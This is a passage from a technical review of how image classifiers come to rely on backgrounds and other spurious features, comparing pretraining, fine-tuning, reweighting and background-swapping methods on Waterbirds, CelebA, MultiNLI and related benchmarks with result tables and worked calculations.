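Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, fine-tuned vision transformers and convolutional networks on the ordinary Waterbirds training set. They used versions pretrained on ImageNet-1k (1.3 million images) and on ImageNet-21k (12.8 million). The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Network | Weights | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k |
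|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, tiny | 5.6 million | 41.8% | 71.7% |
| Transformer, small | 21.8 million | 46.7% | 85.5% |
| Transformer, base | 86.1 million | 44.6% | 89.3% |
| ResNet, 50 layers | 23.5 million | 63.5% | 75.1% |
| ResNet, 101 layers | 42.5 million | 64.9% | 77.5% |
| ResNet, 50 layers, three times as wide | 211 million | 60.3% | 80.5% |

Pretraining on the larger dataset instead of ImageNet-1k raised worst-group accuracy for all six networks, by 12 to 45 points. Transformers did worse than ResNets after pretraining on ImageNet-1k, but mostly better after pretraining on the larger set. Larger networks were consistently more accurate on the worst group only when pretrained on the larger set. The extra data may not explain the transformers' whole gain, because their ImageNet-1k versions were also pretrained with different data augmentation.

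All these networks were fine-tuned on the same skewed pictures, so their pretrained features must affect how much they rely on the background. This is a weaker kind of inheritance from pretraining than the one in the first table. The bird features may be usable after either kind of pretraining, but when they are better, the network learns to rely less on the background.

The fine-tuning recipe can matter as much as the pretraining data. Idrissi and colleagues tuned a ResNet-50 with ordinary ImageNet pretraining, and it reached 85.5%, ten points above the 50-layer ResNet pretrained on the larger dataset.

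Ghosal and colleagues attribute part of the transformers' advantage to global attention, which lets every patch of a picture use information from every other patch. As they restricted attention to closer patches, worst-group accuracy fell steadily, and under the tightest limit the network failed completely on the smallest group. But they applied the limit only at test time, so a network trained with global attention might fail under it for reasons unrelated to the background.

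Izmailov and colleagues compared 78 networks on Waterbirds and found no qualitative difference between transformers and convolutional networks. A ConvNext Large reached 88.9% with ordinary fine-tuning, about the same as the best transformer in their table, so a good result does not require global attention.

Across the 78 networks, those with higher average accuracy generally had higher worst-group accuracy after DFR. Before DFR, the relationship was weaker, and many networks had a worst-group accuracy of about 20% regardless of their average accuracy. Better pretraining thus improved the features more reliably than the weights that ordinary training gave them.

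Pretraining helps even without category labels. Izmailov and colleagues also compared ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet with and without labels. Pretraining with labels worked best, but methods that learn by comparing altered copies of images came close. A network without pretraining was not competitive.

*A²* (2026) reports results for DINOv2, a family of transformers also pretrained without labels. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.7% for the smallest network, with 21 million weights, to 92.8% for the largest, with 1.1 billion. Enlarging the input pictures from 224 to 518 pixels a side raised the smallest network's worst-group accuracy to 81.6%. Because the patch size is fixed, about five times as many patches cover the bird in the larger pictures, so some of the apparent dependence on the background may come from processing the bird too coarsely.

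### Image-text models

CLIP and SigLIP 2 are pretrained on pictures paired with captions. They turn each picture and each caption into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and pretraining brings the embeddings of matching pairs close together. In zero-shot classification, the model classifies a picture without further training by comparing the picture's embedding with those of written class descriptions.

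*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* tests both models on Waterbirds with the standard 95% match between bird type and background. The table gives worst-group accuracy for base-size transformers.

| Method | CLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 51.3% | 50.9% |
| Linear probe, ERM | 61.6% | 67.4% |
| Linear probe, then full fine-tuning, ERM | 72.6% | 70.3% |
| DFR | 91.3% | 92.2% |

The zero-shot classifiers were never trained on the skewed training set, yet their worst-group accuracy is more than 20 points below their average. Captions often describe a bird together with its surroundings, so the models could have learned to associate the two in pretraining. But a zero-shot classifier can also do badly because the words "waterbird" and "landbird" fit the species poorly. Telling the two explanations apart would require testing the models on the same birds against both kinds of background.

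The paper also measures how closely the embedding of a complete picture matches the sum of separate embeddings for the object and the background. With all embeddings scaled to length 1, the score is

S = cosine similarity between v(picture) and v(object) + v

For base-size transformers, average S was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, compared with 0.72 to 0.75 for networks pretrained on labelled ImageNet pictures. The paper takes this as a sign that the background remains strongly encoded. However, embeddings from image-text models tend to point in similar directions, which raises S for any set of pictures. If three unrelated pictures had pairwise similarities of 0.8, S would be 0.84. A linear layer may also be able to ignore an additive background, as the DFR results suggest.

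A stronger test changes only the features. The researchers trained each image encoder further so that a bird's embedding would stay the same across many random backgrounds. They then froze the encoder and fitted an ordinary ERM probe on the skewed Waterbirds images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6% to 92.1% for CLIP and from 67.4% to 93.2% for SigLIP 2. A probe trained on skewed data therefore need not depend heavily on the background if the features contain little information about it.

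The extra training used birds and scenes from the same collections as Waterbirds, which makes this a favourable test. Encoders trained on the same composites with ordinary class labels reached 82.7% and 88.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from exposure to birds on random backgrounds, and the rest from keeping embeddings constant.

### Linear probes against full fine-tuning

Ananya Kumar and colleagues argued in 2022 that full fine-tuning can distort good pretrained features, particularly when the last layer starts from random weights. They proposed fitting a linear probe first and then fine-tuning the whole network, as in the CLIP experiments above.

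A small calculation shows how fine-tuning could deepen a shortcut. Suppose a feature contributes w × a to the margin, where w is its weight in the last layer and a is its strength in the feature extractor. A probe changes only w, so for a given pull from the loss the contribution grows at a rate proportional to a². Full fine-tuning changes both numbers, and the rate becomes

a² + w²

If a starts at 1 and w at 0, the rate starts at 1 for both fine-tuning and a probe. If fine-tuning updates both numbers with the same very small step size, a has grown to 1.41 by the time w reaches 1, and the rate is 3, while a probe's is still 1. Fine-tuning therefore speeds up learning of the features that the last layer already uses. This favours the background early on, but it can also speed up learning of the bird once the exceptions dominate the loss.

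Results from 2026 are mixed. For CLIP, full fine-tuning raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points over the probe, far more than sampling error would explain. For SigLIP 2, the gain was only 2.9 points, which could be chance. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones lowered worst-group accuracy to 67.0% for CLIP and 67.3% for SigLIP 2. If fine-tuning had created the shortcut, moving partway back to the pretrained weights should have raised accuracy on the worst group.

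Mansouri's results for MobileNetV3-small show the opposite pattern. The averages in the table are unweighted, and the average for the fully trained ERM network is calculated from its accuracy on each of the four groups.

| Objective | Layers trained | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Last layer | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| ERM | All layers | 42.3% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | Last layer | 67.3% | 80.9% |
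| Group DRO | All layers | 53.2% | 85.4% |

With both ERM and group DRO, training every layer lowered worst-group accuracy by about 14 points and raised the average by about four. But the experiments also differed in their training settings, so we cannot tell how much of these changes came from training more layers. When only the last layer was trained, it received 1,200 updates, each computed from all the training pictures. When every layer was trained, the ERM network ran for 50 epochs in batches of 32, and the group DRO network ran for 10 epochs in batches of 128.

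Mansouri also tested the fully trained ERM network by cutting out birds and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The network correctly classified 93.2% of waterbirds originally on water when they were pasted onto other water scenes, but only 40.6% when they were pasted onto land. For waterbirds originally on land, accuracy was 40.6% on other land scenes and 92.3% on water. The birds in the two groups are therefore about equally recognisable, and the background causes nearly all of the difference in accuracy.

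Training length could reverse a comparison between a probe and a fine-tuned network. When Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned a small transformer, its average test accuracy stopped rising after 30 epochs, but its accuracy on minority pictures kept rising until about epoch 50. Someone who stopped training at epoch 30 would have underestimated how accurate fine-tuning could make the network on those pictures.

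Comparisons after refitting the last layer give no evidence that fine-tuning destroys the bird features. When Izmailov and colleagues refitted the last layer on balanced data, the fine-tuned ResNet-50 scored 4.7 points higher than the pretrained one, and fine-tuning left ConvNext's score almost unchanged. The gain from whitening is weaker evidence about where the shortcut comes from, because Holstege and colleagues used features already fine-tuned on Waterbirds.

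The evidence best fits the view that fine-tuning selects the background from among usable features, and that pretraining affects how likely it is to be selected. It is still unclear whether fine-tuning then strengthens or weakens the shortcut, and this may depend on the network and the length of training.

### An experiment with only the trainable layers varied

A decisive experiment would keep the pretrained network, the published Waterbirds images, the loss, the class weights and the data augmentation fixed. Researchers would first fit a linear probe, then continue training from it with updates to only the last layer, to the last layer and the last block of layers, or to the whole network. Each version would get the same number of trials to find its best learning rate, weight penalty and training length. Using one learning rate for all three would be unfair, because a rate that suits a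 linear layer can do damage when the whole network is trained.

The researchers should select settings on a validation set with the same skew as the training set, because a balanced one could help hide the shortcut. They should run each version at least five times and record accuracy on all four groups throughout training. It would also help to compare the versions at equal training loss, since a full network can usually fit every exception but a probe may not be able to. Repeating the experiment with an ImageNet ResNet-50, a MobileNet and a CLIP encoder would show whether the conflicting results come from the networks or from the training settings.

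Finally, the researchers would swap the backgrounds of the test birds and refit each last layer on the same balanced pictures. Suppose the swap has a larger effect when more layers are trained. If the refit cannot remove this difference, fine-tuning has harmed the bird features. If it can, fine-tuning has mainly changed how the last layer weights them. If the swap instead has an equally large effect in all three versions, the pretrained features and the skewed data are enough to produce the shortcut. If the effect shrinks as more layers are trained, fine-tuning reduces a shortcut that the probe already had.

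## Is a different loss enough when counterexamples are few or absent?

Group DRO, the margin-control losses and whitening all raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without adding training pictures. If the average cross-entropy loss is the main fault, a better loss should keep working as mismatched pictures become rarer. But if the main fault is that the data contain too little evidence about which feature matters, no loss can do much, and someone has to supply the missing information. The cleanest test is to remove the 240 mismatched training pictures, because only they distinguish a rule based on the bird from one based on the background.

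### When bird and background always match

Suppose every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land. A rule that uses the bird and a rule that uses the background then give the same answer for every picture, and both can reach zero loss. Group labels add no information, because the two remaining groups are the same as the two classes.

When every bird in the training set appears on its matching background, classifying birds and classifying backgrounds use the same pictures with the same labels. Any given training procedure would therefore produce the same network for both tasks. But the right answers for a gull in a forest are opposite, "water" for the bird and "land" for the background, so the network must get every such mismatched picture wrong on one of the tasks, and no loss can make it accurate on both. Kirichenko and colleagues' results are consistent with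 this. With a 100% match, their networks' worst-group accuracy was 38.4% for birds and 36.1% for backgrounds.

The outcome therefore depends on which features the model finds easier to use. In Puli and colleagues' toy model, leave out the noise and let c and s be the contributions of the core feature and the shortcut to the margin. With B = 10 and no exceptions, the smallest weights that give every example a margin of 1 minimise

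c² + s²/100 subject to c + s = 1

The solution is s = 100/101 and c = 1/101, so the shortcut supplies about 99% of the margin. A new mismatched example has a margin of 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98. With the same training labels but a shortcut strength of B = 0.5, the core feature would supply 80% of the margin and the model would classify mismatched examples correctly.

Changing the loss doesn't change this split. Apart from the sign of the label, all the examples have the same two feature values, so if the weights start at zero, every gradient step moves them in the ratio 1 to 10. Cross-entropy, squared error and spectral decoupling differ only in how far they move the weights. Whitening can't separate the two features either, because they never vary independently.

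A single exception can reverse the result, because the margins then have to satisfy both c + s ≥ 1 and c − s ≥ 1, and the smallest-norm solution is c = 1 and s = 0. But this holds only if the model cannot memorise the exception. With 10,000 noise coordinates, as in the earlier worked case, fitting one exception through its noise adds only about 0.0004 to the squared norm, and the shortcut's share returns to 99%.

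### Swapping backgrounds

In June 2026, Roder and Schweighofer trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with and without its minority groups. Their own method, automated background swapping, creates the missing combinations from the training pictures:

1. An annotator marks the squares of a 16-by-16 grid that contain the bird in 287 training pictures, which took a little over four hours.
2. A small network learns from these marks to find the bird in all the training pictures.
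3. A pretrained image generator fills the hole that each bird leaves in its background.
4. During training, the program pastes each bird onto a background taken from a waterbird picture half of the time and from a landbird picture the other half. It also resizes, shifts and rotates the bird.

The last step breaks the correlation without background labels, because a picture's class almost always indicates its background. The network then trains on the new pictures with ordinary cross-entropy.

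The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs. It includes a 2021 method by Chang and colleagues that also alters foregrounds and backgrounds, and adds two terms to the loss.

| Method | Information beyond pictures and class labels | With minority groups | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| ERM with heavy augmentation | None | 74.3% | 15.9% |
| Group DRO | Group labels | 82.2% | 27.6% |
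| DFR | Group labels for the refit | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Chang and colleagues | Outline of the bird in every training picture | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Background swapping | 287 marked pictures, pretrained generator | 93.0% | 92.2% |

Without the minority groups, group DRO and DFR did no better than ERM. Background swapping lost less than a point. Since it uses the same loss as ERM, its lead of almost 59 points must come from the changed images.

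The network may have learned bird features despite the low result for DFR. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network without the minority groups, and it did well once they refitted its last layer on balanced pictures. The skewed pictures lacked evidence that the bird features were the ones to use.

The background has to vary independently of the bird, so more varied pictures are not enough by themselves. The heavy augmentation, which blended pictures, pasted patches of one onto another and changed colours, more than halved ERM's accuracy when the minority groups were absent. When Roder and Schweighofer drew backgrounds at random from the whole collection, worst-group accuracy was 91.7%, even though most of the backgrounds showed land. Realistic filling mattered little, since simple methods such as using the picture's average colour lowered accuracy by only a few points. Accurate marking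 mattered more, and accuracy fell sharply when the marks covered only squares entirely inside the bird.

Counterexamples still influenced the test, because Roder and Schweighofer tuned every method with the minority groups present, partly by worst-group validation accuracy, and reused the settings after removing those groups. The baselines might have done better with settings chosen for the harder task, but the argument from identical labels gives little reason to expect a large improvement.

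The information can also come as an instruction. Qwen3-VL, a general model that takes pictures and text, reached 70.6% without training on Waterbirds when prompted to ignore the background. Roder and Schweighofer report that its accuracy dropped significantly without that instruction.

### Removing the background from the features

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (May 2026) supplies the information earlier, through the extra encoder training that keeps a bird's embedding constant across random backgrounds. A frozen copy of the encoder embeds each cut-out bird on ten random scenes, and the average of those embeddings is the training target for that bird. The average keeps what the pictures share, mainly the bird.

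The next table compares the worst-group accuracy of an ERM probe on the frozen encoder at the usual 95% match between bird and background and at 100%. The control encoder was trained on the same pasted pictures, but to predict the class with cross-entropy.

| Encoder training | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
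| Control, cross-entropy | 82.7% | 71.4% | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| Constant embeddings | 92.1% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

With constant embeddings, removing every counterexample from the Waterbirds training set made almost no difference. The researchers trained the encoder on birds from CUB, excluding all photographs in the Waterbirds validation and test sets, which left the same 4,795 birds as the training set. The new information was the outline of each bird and scenes unrelated to its class.

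With outlines for only 50 birds, each cut out and placed on at least 16 scenes, CLIP's worst-group accuracy stayed within 3 points of the full result. Using rectangular boxes instead of outlines lowered worst-group accuracy from 91.6% to 82.5%, probably because a box includes some of the original background.

The gap of about 20 points between CLIP's control and the full method is the best evidence here that the objective matters as well as the data. However, the final probe was trained on fully correlated pictures in both cases, so it could exploit any background information left in the control's features. Roder and Schweighofer trained their final classifier on swapped backgrounds, and cross-entropy was enough to reach 92.2%. The control's score also depended heavily on CLIP's pretraining data, ranging from 63.6% to 87.4% across four versions.

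### What methods need when 5% of the pictures are exceptions

In the standard setting, where 95% of training pictures have a background that matches the bird, a method can reach 90% without new pictures if it finds the exceptions and gives them enough influence. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* sorts methods by the group labels they use, and the table adds what the methods use those labels for.

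| Method | Use of group labels | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 62.6% |
| Just Train Twice | Choosing settings | 83.8% |
| Automatic feature reweighting | Choosing settings | 90.4% |
| Optimal transport reweighting | Computing weights from validation pictures | 90.9% |
| Group DRO | Training and choosing settings | 90.6% |

Reaching about 90% therefore doesn't require group labels for the training set. Optimal transport reweighting uses pretrained features to compare each training picture with validation pictures of the same class from the minority groups. Training pictures that resemble those validation pictures get larger weights in an otherwise ordinary ERM run. On average, a waterbird on land gets about 10 times the weight it would have if all pictures counted equally, and a landbird on land gets 0.31 times. The 240 counterexamples then carry about 36% of the total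 weight instead of 5%.

But the published validation set contains 599 labelled birds on the wrong background, two and a half times as many as the training set. A method that uses only validation labels therefore has access to more identified counterexamples than group DRO has in training.

*NeuronTune* (2025) describes a stricter setting with no group labels, as in standard ERM training. Results in this setting are harder to compare because some papers, such as *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, still choose every final network by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels.

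Generated pictures add little once a method has both the counterexamples and their group labels. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) generated four new backgrounds for every training picture, trained the network to give matching features to different versions of the same bird, and then fine-tuned it with group DRO. Worst-group accuracy was 92.5%, compared with 91.6% for group DRO without the generated pictures, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without the feature-matching stage, it was 89.6%. The method also needs group labels and pretrained models to detect birds, outline them and generate scenes.

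Choosing among the existing pictures has limits too. In *Mind the Tail*, training on a selected tenth of the pictures gave 68.6%, compared with 52.3% for a random tenth, but no selected subset beat the 80.1% from training on all of them.

Researchers could separate the effect of the loss from that of the data by lowering the number of mismatched pictures in steps from 839, the total for training and validation, to zero. At each step, every method would get the same pictures and labels, including those used to choose its settings. If training with a new loss reaches the same accuracy as ERM with fewer mismatched pictures, the new loss uses the data better. If the two methods become equally accurate well before the number reaches zero, the choice of loss matters only when mismatched pictures are plentiful.

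### Balancing the classes

Class labels are always available, so an easy remedy is to balance waterbirds and landbirds. The simplest method, subsetting, discards landbirds until the classes are the same size. Upsampling keeps every picture but draws waterbirds more often, and upweighting gives waterbirds more weight in the loss. In their 2024 study of fine-tuning, LaBonte and colleagues also tried a mixture, which discards some of the larger class and then draws equally from both. The table shows how many pictures to expect in each group.

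| Training set | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,498 | 184 | 56 | 1,057 |
| Mixture, trimmed to 2:1 | 2,115 | 111 | 56 | 1,057 |
| Subsetting | 1,057 | 56 | 56 | 1,057 |

In every row, 95% of each class is still on the matching background, so balancing the classes can correct only a general bias towards predicting "landbird". Subsetting also discards about 70% of the landbirds on water, which are among the few pictures that contradict the background rule.

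The Waterbirds results are as expected from these numbers. Idrissi and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% with ERM, 86.1% with class upsampling and 82.4% with class subsetting. Drawing equally from all four groups, which does break the correlation, gave 87.6%. LaBonte and colleagues also found that subsetting lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, which they attribute to the loss of landbirds on water. With ConvNeXt-V2, a newer convolutional network, the mixture reached 81.1% and upsampling 79.9%, though a difference this small could be chance.

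Subsetting can help when the rare group belongs to the smaller class. In CelebA's portraits, the only small group is blond men, and blond people are the smaller class, so subsetting keeps all the blond men and raises their share. It was the best method LaBonte and colleagues tried on CelebA, with a worst-group accuracy of 74.1%. With upsampling or upweighting, worst-group accuracy fell during long training runs until it was no better than without balancing, probably because the network memorised the few blond men it saw so often. Stopping early at the right point appears to prevent the fall, but choosing that point usually requires group labels.

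### How much comes from choosing the model

To measure how much the choice of settings and checkpoint matters, Idrissi and colleagues chose them once by worst-group validation accuracy and once by average validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, a collection of online comments. The last column is calculated from the drops they report.

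| Training method | Selected by worst group | Selected by average |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Class upsampling | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Group upsampling | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Group subsetting | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Moving from ERM to group DRO gained 7 points when both used worst-group selection. Worst-group selection itself gained 10 to 20 points for the methods in the table. ERM with group labels used only for selection beat group DRO with group labels used only for training by about 8 points. Much of the apparent benefit of a new loss can therefore come from the validation labels used to tune it.

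Using group labels in training still makes results less sensitive to tuning. On Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues' five best ERM settings out of 50 spanned 6.2 points, compared with 1.8 for group DRO and 1.1 for group subsetting. Someone with time for only a few trials would gain more from these methods than a comparison of the best results suggests.

On Waterbirds itself, selection without group labels often works almost as well as selection with them. In Puli and colleagues' tests, selecting by average accuracy across classes instead of worst-group accuracy lowered the score by at most 3.8 points. LaBonte and colleagues selected by the accuracy of the worse class and got the same method as with worst-group selection, which scored 81.1%.

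The validation set's balanced backgrounds probably explain much of this. If a change in settings raises accuracy on waterbirds on land from 60% to 90%, accuracy on the whole waterbird class rises by 15 points on the published validation set, but by only 1.5 points on one where 95% of waterbirds are on water. If the validation set has no mismatched pictures, the improvement can't be measured, with or without group labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* lists missing validation groups as an open problem for its own method.

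Group labels can also mislead when there are few examples. In *ShakyPrepend* (2026), a study of learning across many groups, tuning for the worst group helped with 26,000 training examples per run, but with 260 it could leave the worst-group loss higher than tuning for the total loss did. Delzer and Bender found only a fragile link between validation and test results on the Follicles image dataset, even with correct group labels. With labels from an automatic method for finding spurious features, the link disappeared, and choosing a model by validation score was about as good as choosing at random.

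## Do the Waterbirds findings hold on other data and larger models?

Waterbirds is an unusually simple dataset of composite pictures, with two classes and a single two-valued spurious feature known in advance. Its smallest group has only 56 training pictures, and its birds look much like those in ImageNet. Hill and colleagues also point out that, of the four standard benchmarks they use, only Waterbirds has held-out data with a different mix of groups from the training data.

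Any of these properties could limit how far a finding carries over.

### Wrong labels in Waterbirds

*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) reports two faults in the Waterbirds dataset. Some of the background landscapes already contained birds, so the finished picture can show a waterbird and a landbird together. Some landbirds are mislabeled as waterbirds because their names resemble those of waterbirds.

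Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, attributes two mislabelled species to substring matching, in which a program looks for a waterbird's name anywhere in the species name. The list of waterbirds includes "tern", which also appears in "Eastern" and "Western". A table of CUB species in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) marks three such landbirds as "water": the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee.

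CUB has about 59 photographs per species, so three mislabelled species would account for about 177 photographs. That is 1.5% of the dataset but almost 7% of the photographs labelled "waterbird". About 72 of them would be in the training set, 68 on water backgrounds and four on land.

These errors make the background more useful for predicting the label. A meadowlark on a lake that is labelled "waterbird" looks like a landbird on water, and the training set has only 184 correctly labelled pictures of that kind. So about 27% of the pictures that show a landbird on water would have the label "waterbird". A network can still fit the mislabelled pictures without using the background if it learns the three species as exceptions. Puli and colleagues' premise that the species determines the label therefore still holds, but the rule the network has to learn is more complicated than separating landbirds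 from waterbirds.

About 7% of the waterbirds in the test set have wrong labels, so a network that recognised every bird correctly would have a worst-group accuracy of at most about 93%. Several of the best published results are between 92% and 94%, so some of the remaining errors may be errors in the labels, although a network that has learned the wrong labels can score above 93%.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues corrected the labels and removed the pictures with several birds. ERM then reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, which they compare with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues reported. Correcting the labels probably explains only part of this difference, because other researchers have reached 85.5% on the original labels with well-tuned ERM, and removing confusing pictures makes the test easier. Group DRO reached 89.3% on the corrected set, no better than its best results on the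 original one. Training the same network on the same pictures with the old and new labels would isolate the effect of the labels. Hill and colleagues mention the label errors but keep the standard labels.

Some of CUB's species labels are also wrong. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) describes a corrected version that leaves out 119 photographs because their true species is not among the 200 in the collection. Most labeling errors probably matter little for Waterbirds, since a gull labeled as the wrong species of gull is still classed as a waterbird.

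### How far benchmarks agree

If Waterbirds measured a general ability to resist spurious features, methods that do well on it should also do well on other benchmarks. In September 2024, *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* tested this by taking the worst-group accuracies published in *Change is Hard* and calculating the correlation between methods' scores for each pair of datasets. The correlation was only mildly positive for Waterbirds and CelebA, and it was negative for Waterbirds and NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in settings such as grass, rock and water. DFR ranked first on Waterbirds and second to last on NICO++.

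The methods averaged 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, but their scores were similarly spread out, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points. A ceiling reached by all the methods on one dataset therefore does not explain the disagreement.

To explain such differences, the researchers measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious feature. They train one network by ERM and another with each picture weighted inversely to the size of its group, then compare the probabilities that the two networks give to the correct labels in the worst test group:

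K = log(probability under the reweighted network / probability under the ERM network)

A high K means that countering the skew helps the worst group. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds, 2.39 for CelebA and −0.47 for NICO++. Reweighting did not help on NICO++, so the errors there probably have causes other than the skew, such as unfamiliar or difficult objects. The last-layer view concerns errors due to a spurious feature, so DFR's low rank on NICO++ is weak evidence against it.

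In altered versions of Waterbirds, K rose when bird and background matched more often, which fits the averaging view. It also rose when the researchers added noise to the bird and fell when they added noise to the background, as the signal-strength view predicts.

The researchers recommend ignoring benchmarks that fail basic checks: ERM should do much worse on some groups than others, methods should get different scores, and benchmarks with similar K should agree more. For a new dataset, they recommend calculating K and using the method that works best on the valid benchmark with the closest K.

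They tested both approaches on eight datasets, treating each in turn as new. Choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks gives a mean worst-group accuracy of 71.5%, compared with 72.3% when averaging over only valid benchmarks and 71.8% when using the closest benchmark. Using the closest benchmark was best or tied for best on five of the eight datasets, but it never beat the better alternative by more than 1.1 points. On MetaShift, a task of telling cats from dogs indoors and outdoors, it scored 7.7 points lower than averaging over valid benchmarks. These results support discarding invalid benchmarks slightly more than they support matching K. Calculating K also requires group labels, which someone with a new dataset may not have.

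### Hair colour in CelebA

CelebA tests whether the findings hold for photographs that are not composites. Its training set has 162,770 portraits, of which 1,387, or 0.85%, show blond men. That is 25 times as many pictures as in the smallest Waterbirds group, but a slightly smaller share of the training set.

Alavi compared methods on CelebA and several other datasets, using an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 and the same optimiser throughout. UrbanCars has two spurious features, the background and a second object beside the car. Spawrious shows dogs in different locations. Its one-to-one version links each breed with one location, and its many-to-many version links groups of breeds with groups of locations. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs for the ResNet. The last column is for a CLIP model that was not trained on these datasets.

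| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | DFR | CLIP, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 86.3% | 92.2% | 71.0% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | 87.6% | 89.9% | 80.6% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 80.5% | 86.9% | 70.4% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | 80.1% | 71.9% | 78.3% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | 40.2% | 44.1% | 78.5% |

ERM did much worse on CelebA than on Waterbirds, even though CelebA has far more examples in its smallest group. That group's share of the data seems to matter more than its number of examples, as the averaging view predicts, but the two tasks are so different that the comparison is only rough.

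CelebA also supports the last-layer view. Refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 45 points, so the network must already have had usable features for hair colour in both men and women. These features are harder to attribute to pretraining than those for Waterbirds, because ImageNet has no categories for hair colour.

Results on CelebA also give some support to the wide-margin view. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 83.2% for spectral decoupling, compared with 47.2% for ERM. However, the settings for spectral decoupling were chosen using group labels, while those for ERM were not, so spectral decoupling's penalty on large scores accounts for only part of the gap.

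Editing the spurious feature is harder on CelebA, because gender affects the whole face and hair and can't be pasted in like a background. Alavi used an image generator to edit the suspected feature and then retrained the last layer. Worst-group accuracy was 42.8%, compared with 43.5% for the same retraining without edits. On Waterbirds, generated edits reached 80.0% and exact background swaps reached 94.0%. The success of background swapping therefore depends partly on how easily the spurious feature can be separated from the core one.

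### Negation words in MultiNLI

In MultiNLI, the model classifies pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is negation words such as "never" in the second sentence, because they are common in contradictions. The three classes are equal in size, so a bias toward the largest class cannot explain the errors.

ERM and group DRO both scored about 66% on MultiNLI in Sagawa and colleagues' standard runs. The reason is probably that negation words are not the main cause of the errors, and some kinds of sentence pair may simply be harder than others. In the comparison of benchmarks, K is −0.15 for MultiNLI, although ERM's accuracy differs between groups about as much as it does on Waterbirds. Reweighting the groups also did not make the correct labels in the worst group more probable.

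This casts some doubt on all five explanations, since each assumes that the model fails because it relies on the spurious feature. However, group DRO reached 75.6% with more tuning, the best result of any method in that comparison, so the groups still have some relevance. The researchers also stress that MultiNLI's creators did not design it to test spurious features.

### Slowly learned features and more classes

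The background in Waterbirds is easy to learn early. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) introduces a dataset, SpuCoSun, to test what happens when the spurious feature takes longer to learn. It has four classes, 16 groups and two versions: a fast one, in which the spurious feature varies little from picture to picture, and a slow one, in which it varies more. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

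| Method | Slow spurious feature | Fast spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 29.3% | 21.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 55.8% | 63.5% |
| DFR | 67.3% | 68.2% |
| Group balancing | 69.9% | 64.4% |

ERM did 7.4 points better with the slow feature, which is the direction the signal-strength view predicts. It still failed badly, with an average accuracy of 96.0% but a worst-group accuracy of 29.3%. Even the slow feature is easier to learn than the core one, so the experiment does not show what happens when the network learns the core feature first.

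Just Train Twice did worse with the slow feature, probably because a network's early mistakes include fewer counterexamples if it does not yet rely on the spurious feature. DFR hardly changed, since it does not depend on the order of learning.

Refitting the last layer did about as well as balancing the groups while training the whole network, which also fits the last-layer view. But neither method exceeded 70%, compared with around 90% on Waterbirds. With 16 groups, the features may be too poor or the balanced data too scarce, and these figures don't show which.

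Many-to-many Spawrious is a clearer problem for the last-layer view. DFR raised worst-group accuracy by only ten points, to 44.1%, and group DRO did no better. CLIP reached 78.5%, so the breeds are recognisable in the pictures. Fine-tuning may have weakened the ResNet's features for recognising the breeds, or the refit may have had too few pictures of breeds in unusual places.

### More than one spurious feature

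With a single spurious feature, making a network less dependent on it should help the minority groups. With two, it can harm some of them. Alavi proves this for a linear model in which the features are independent within each class. If all the training data are replaced by [each example's edited version], dependence on an edited feature disappears, and the margin is

margin = core feature + spurious features that match the label − spurious features that do not

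The sum includes only the features the model still uses. In one version of the result, a feature that matches the label in a fraction ρ of training examples contributes log(ρ/(1 − ρ)). This is 2.94 for a background that matches the label in 95% of examples and 2.20 for a watermark that matches it in 90%.

Suppose the bird contributes 2 to the margin. A gull in a forest with the usual watermark for waterbirds has a margin of 2 − 2.94 + 2.20 = 1.26, so the model classifies it correctly. If training removes the dependence on the watermark, the margin falls to 2 − 2.94 = −0.94 and the model gets it wrong, because the watermark no longer offsets the misleading background.

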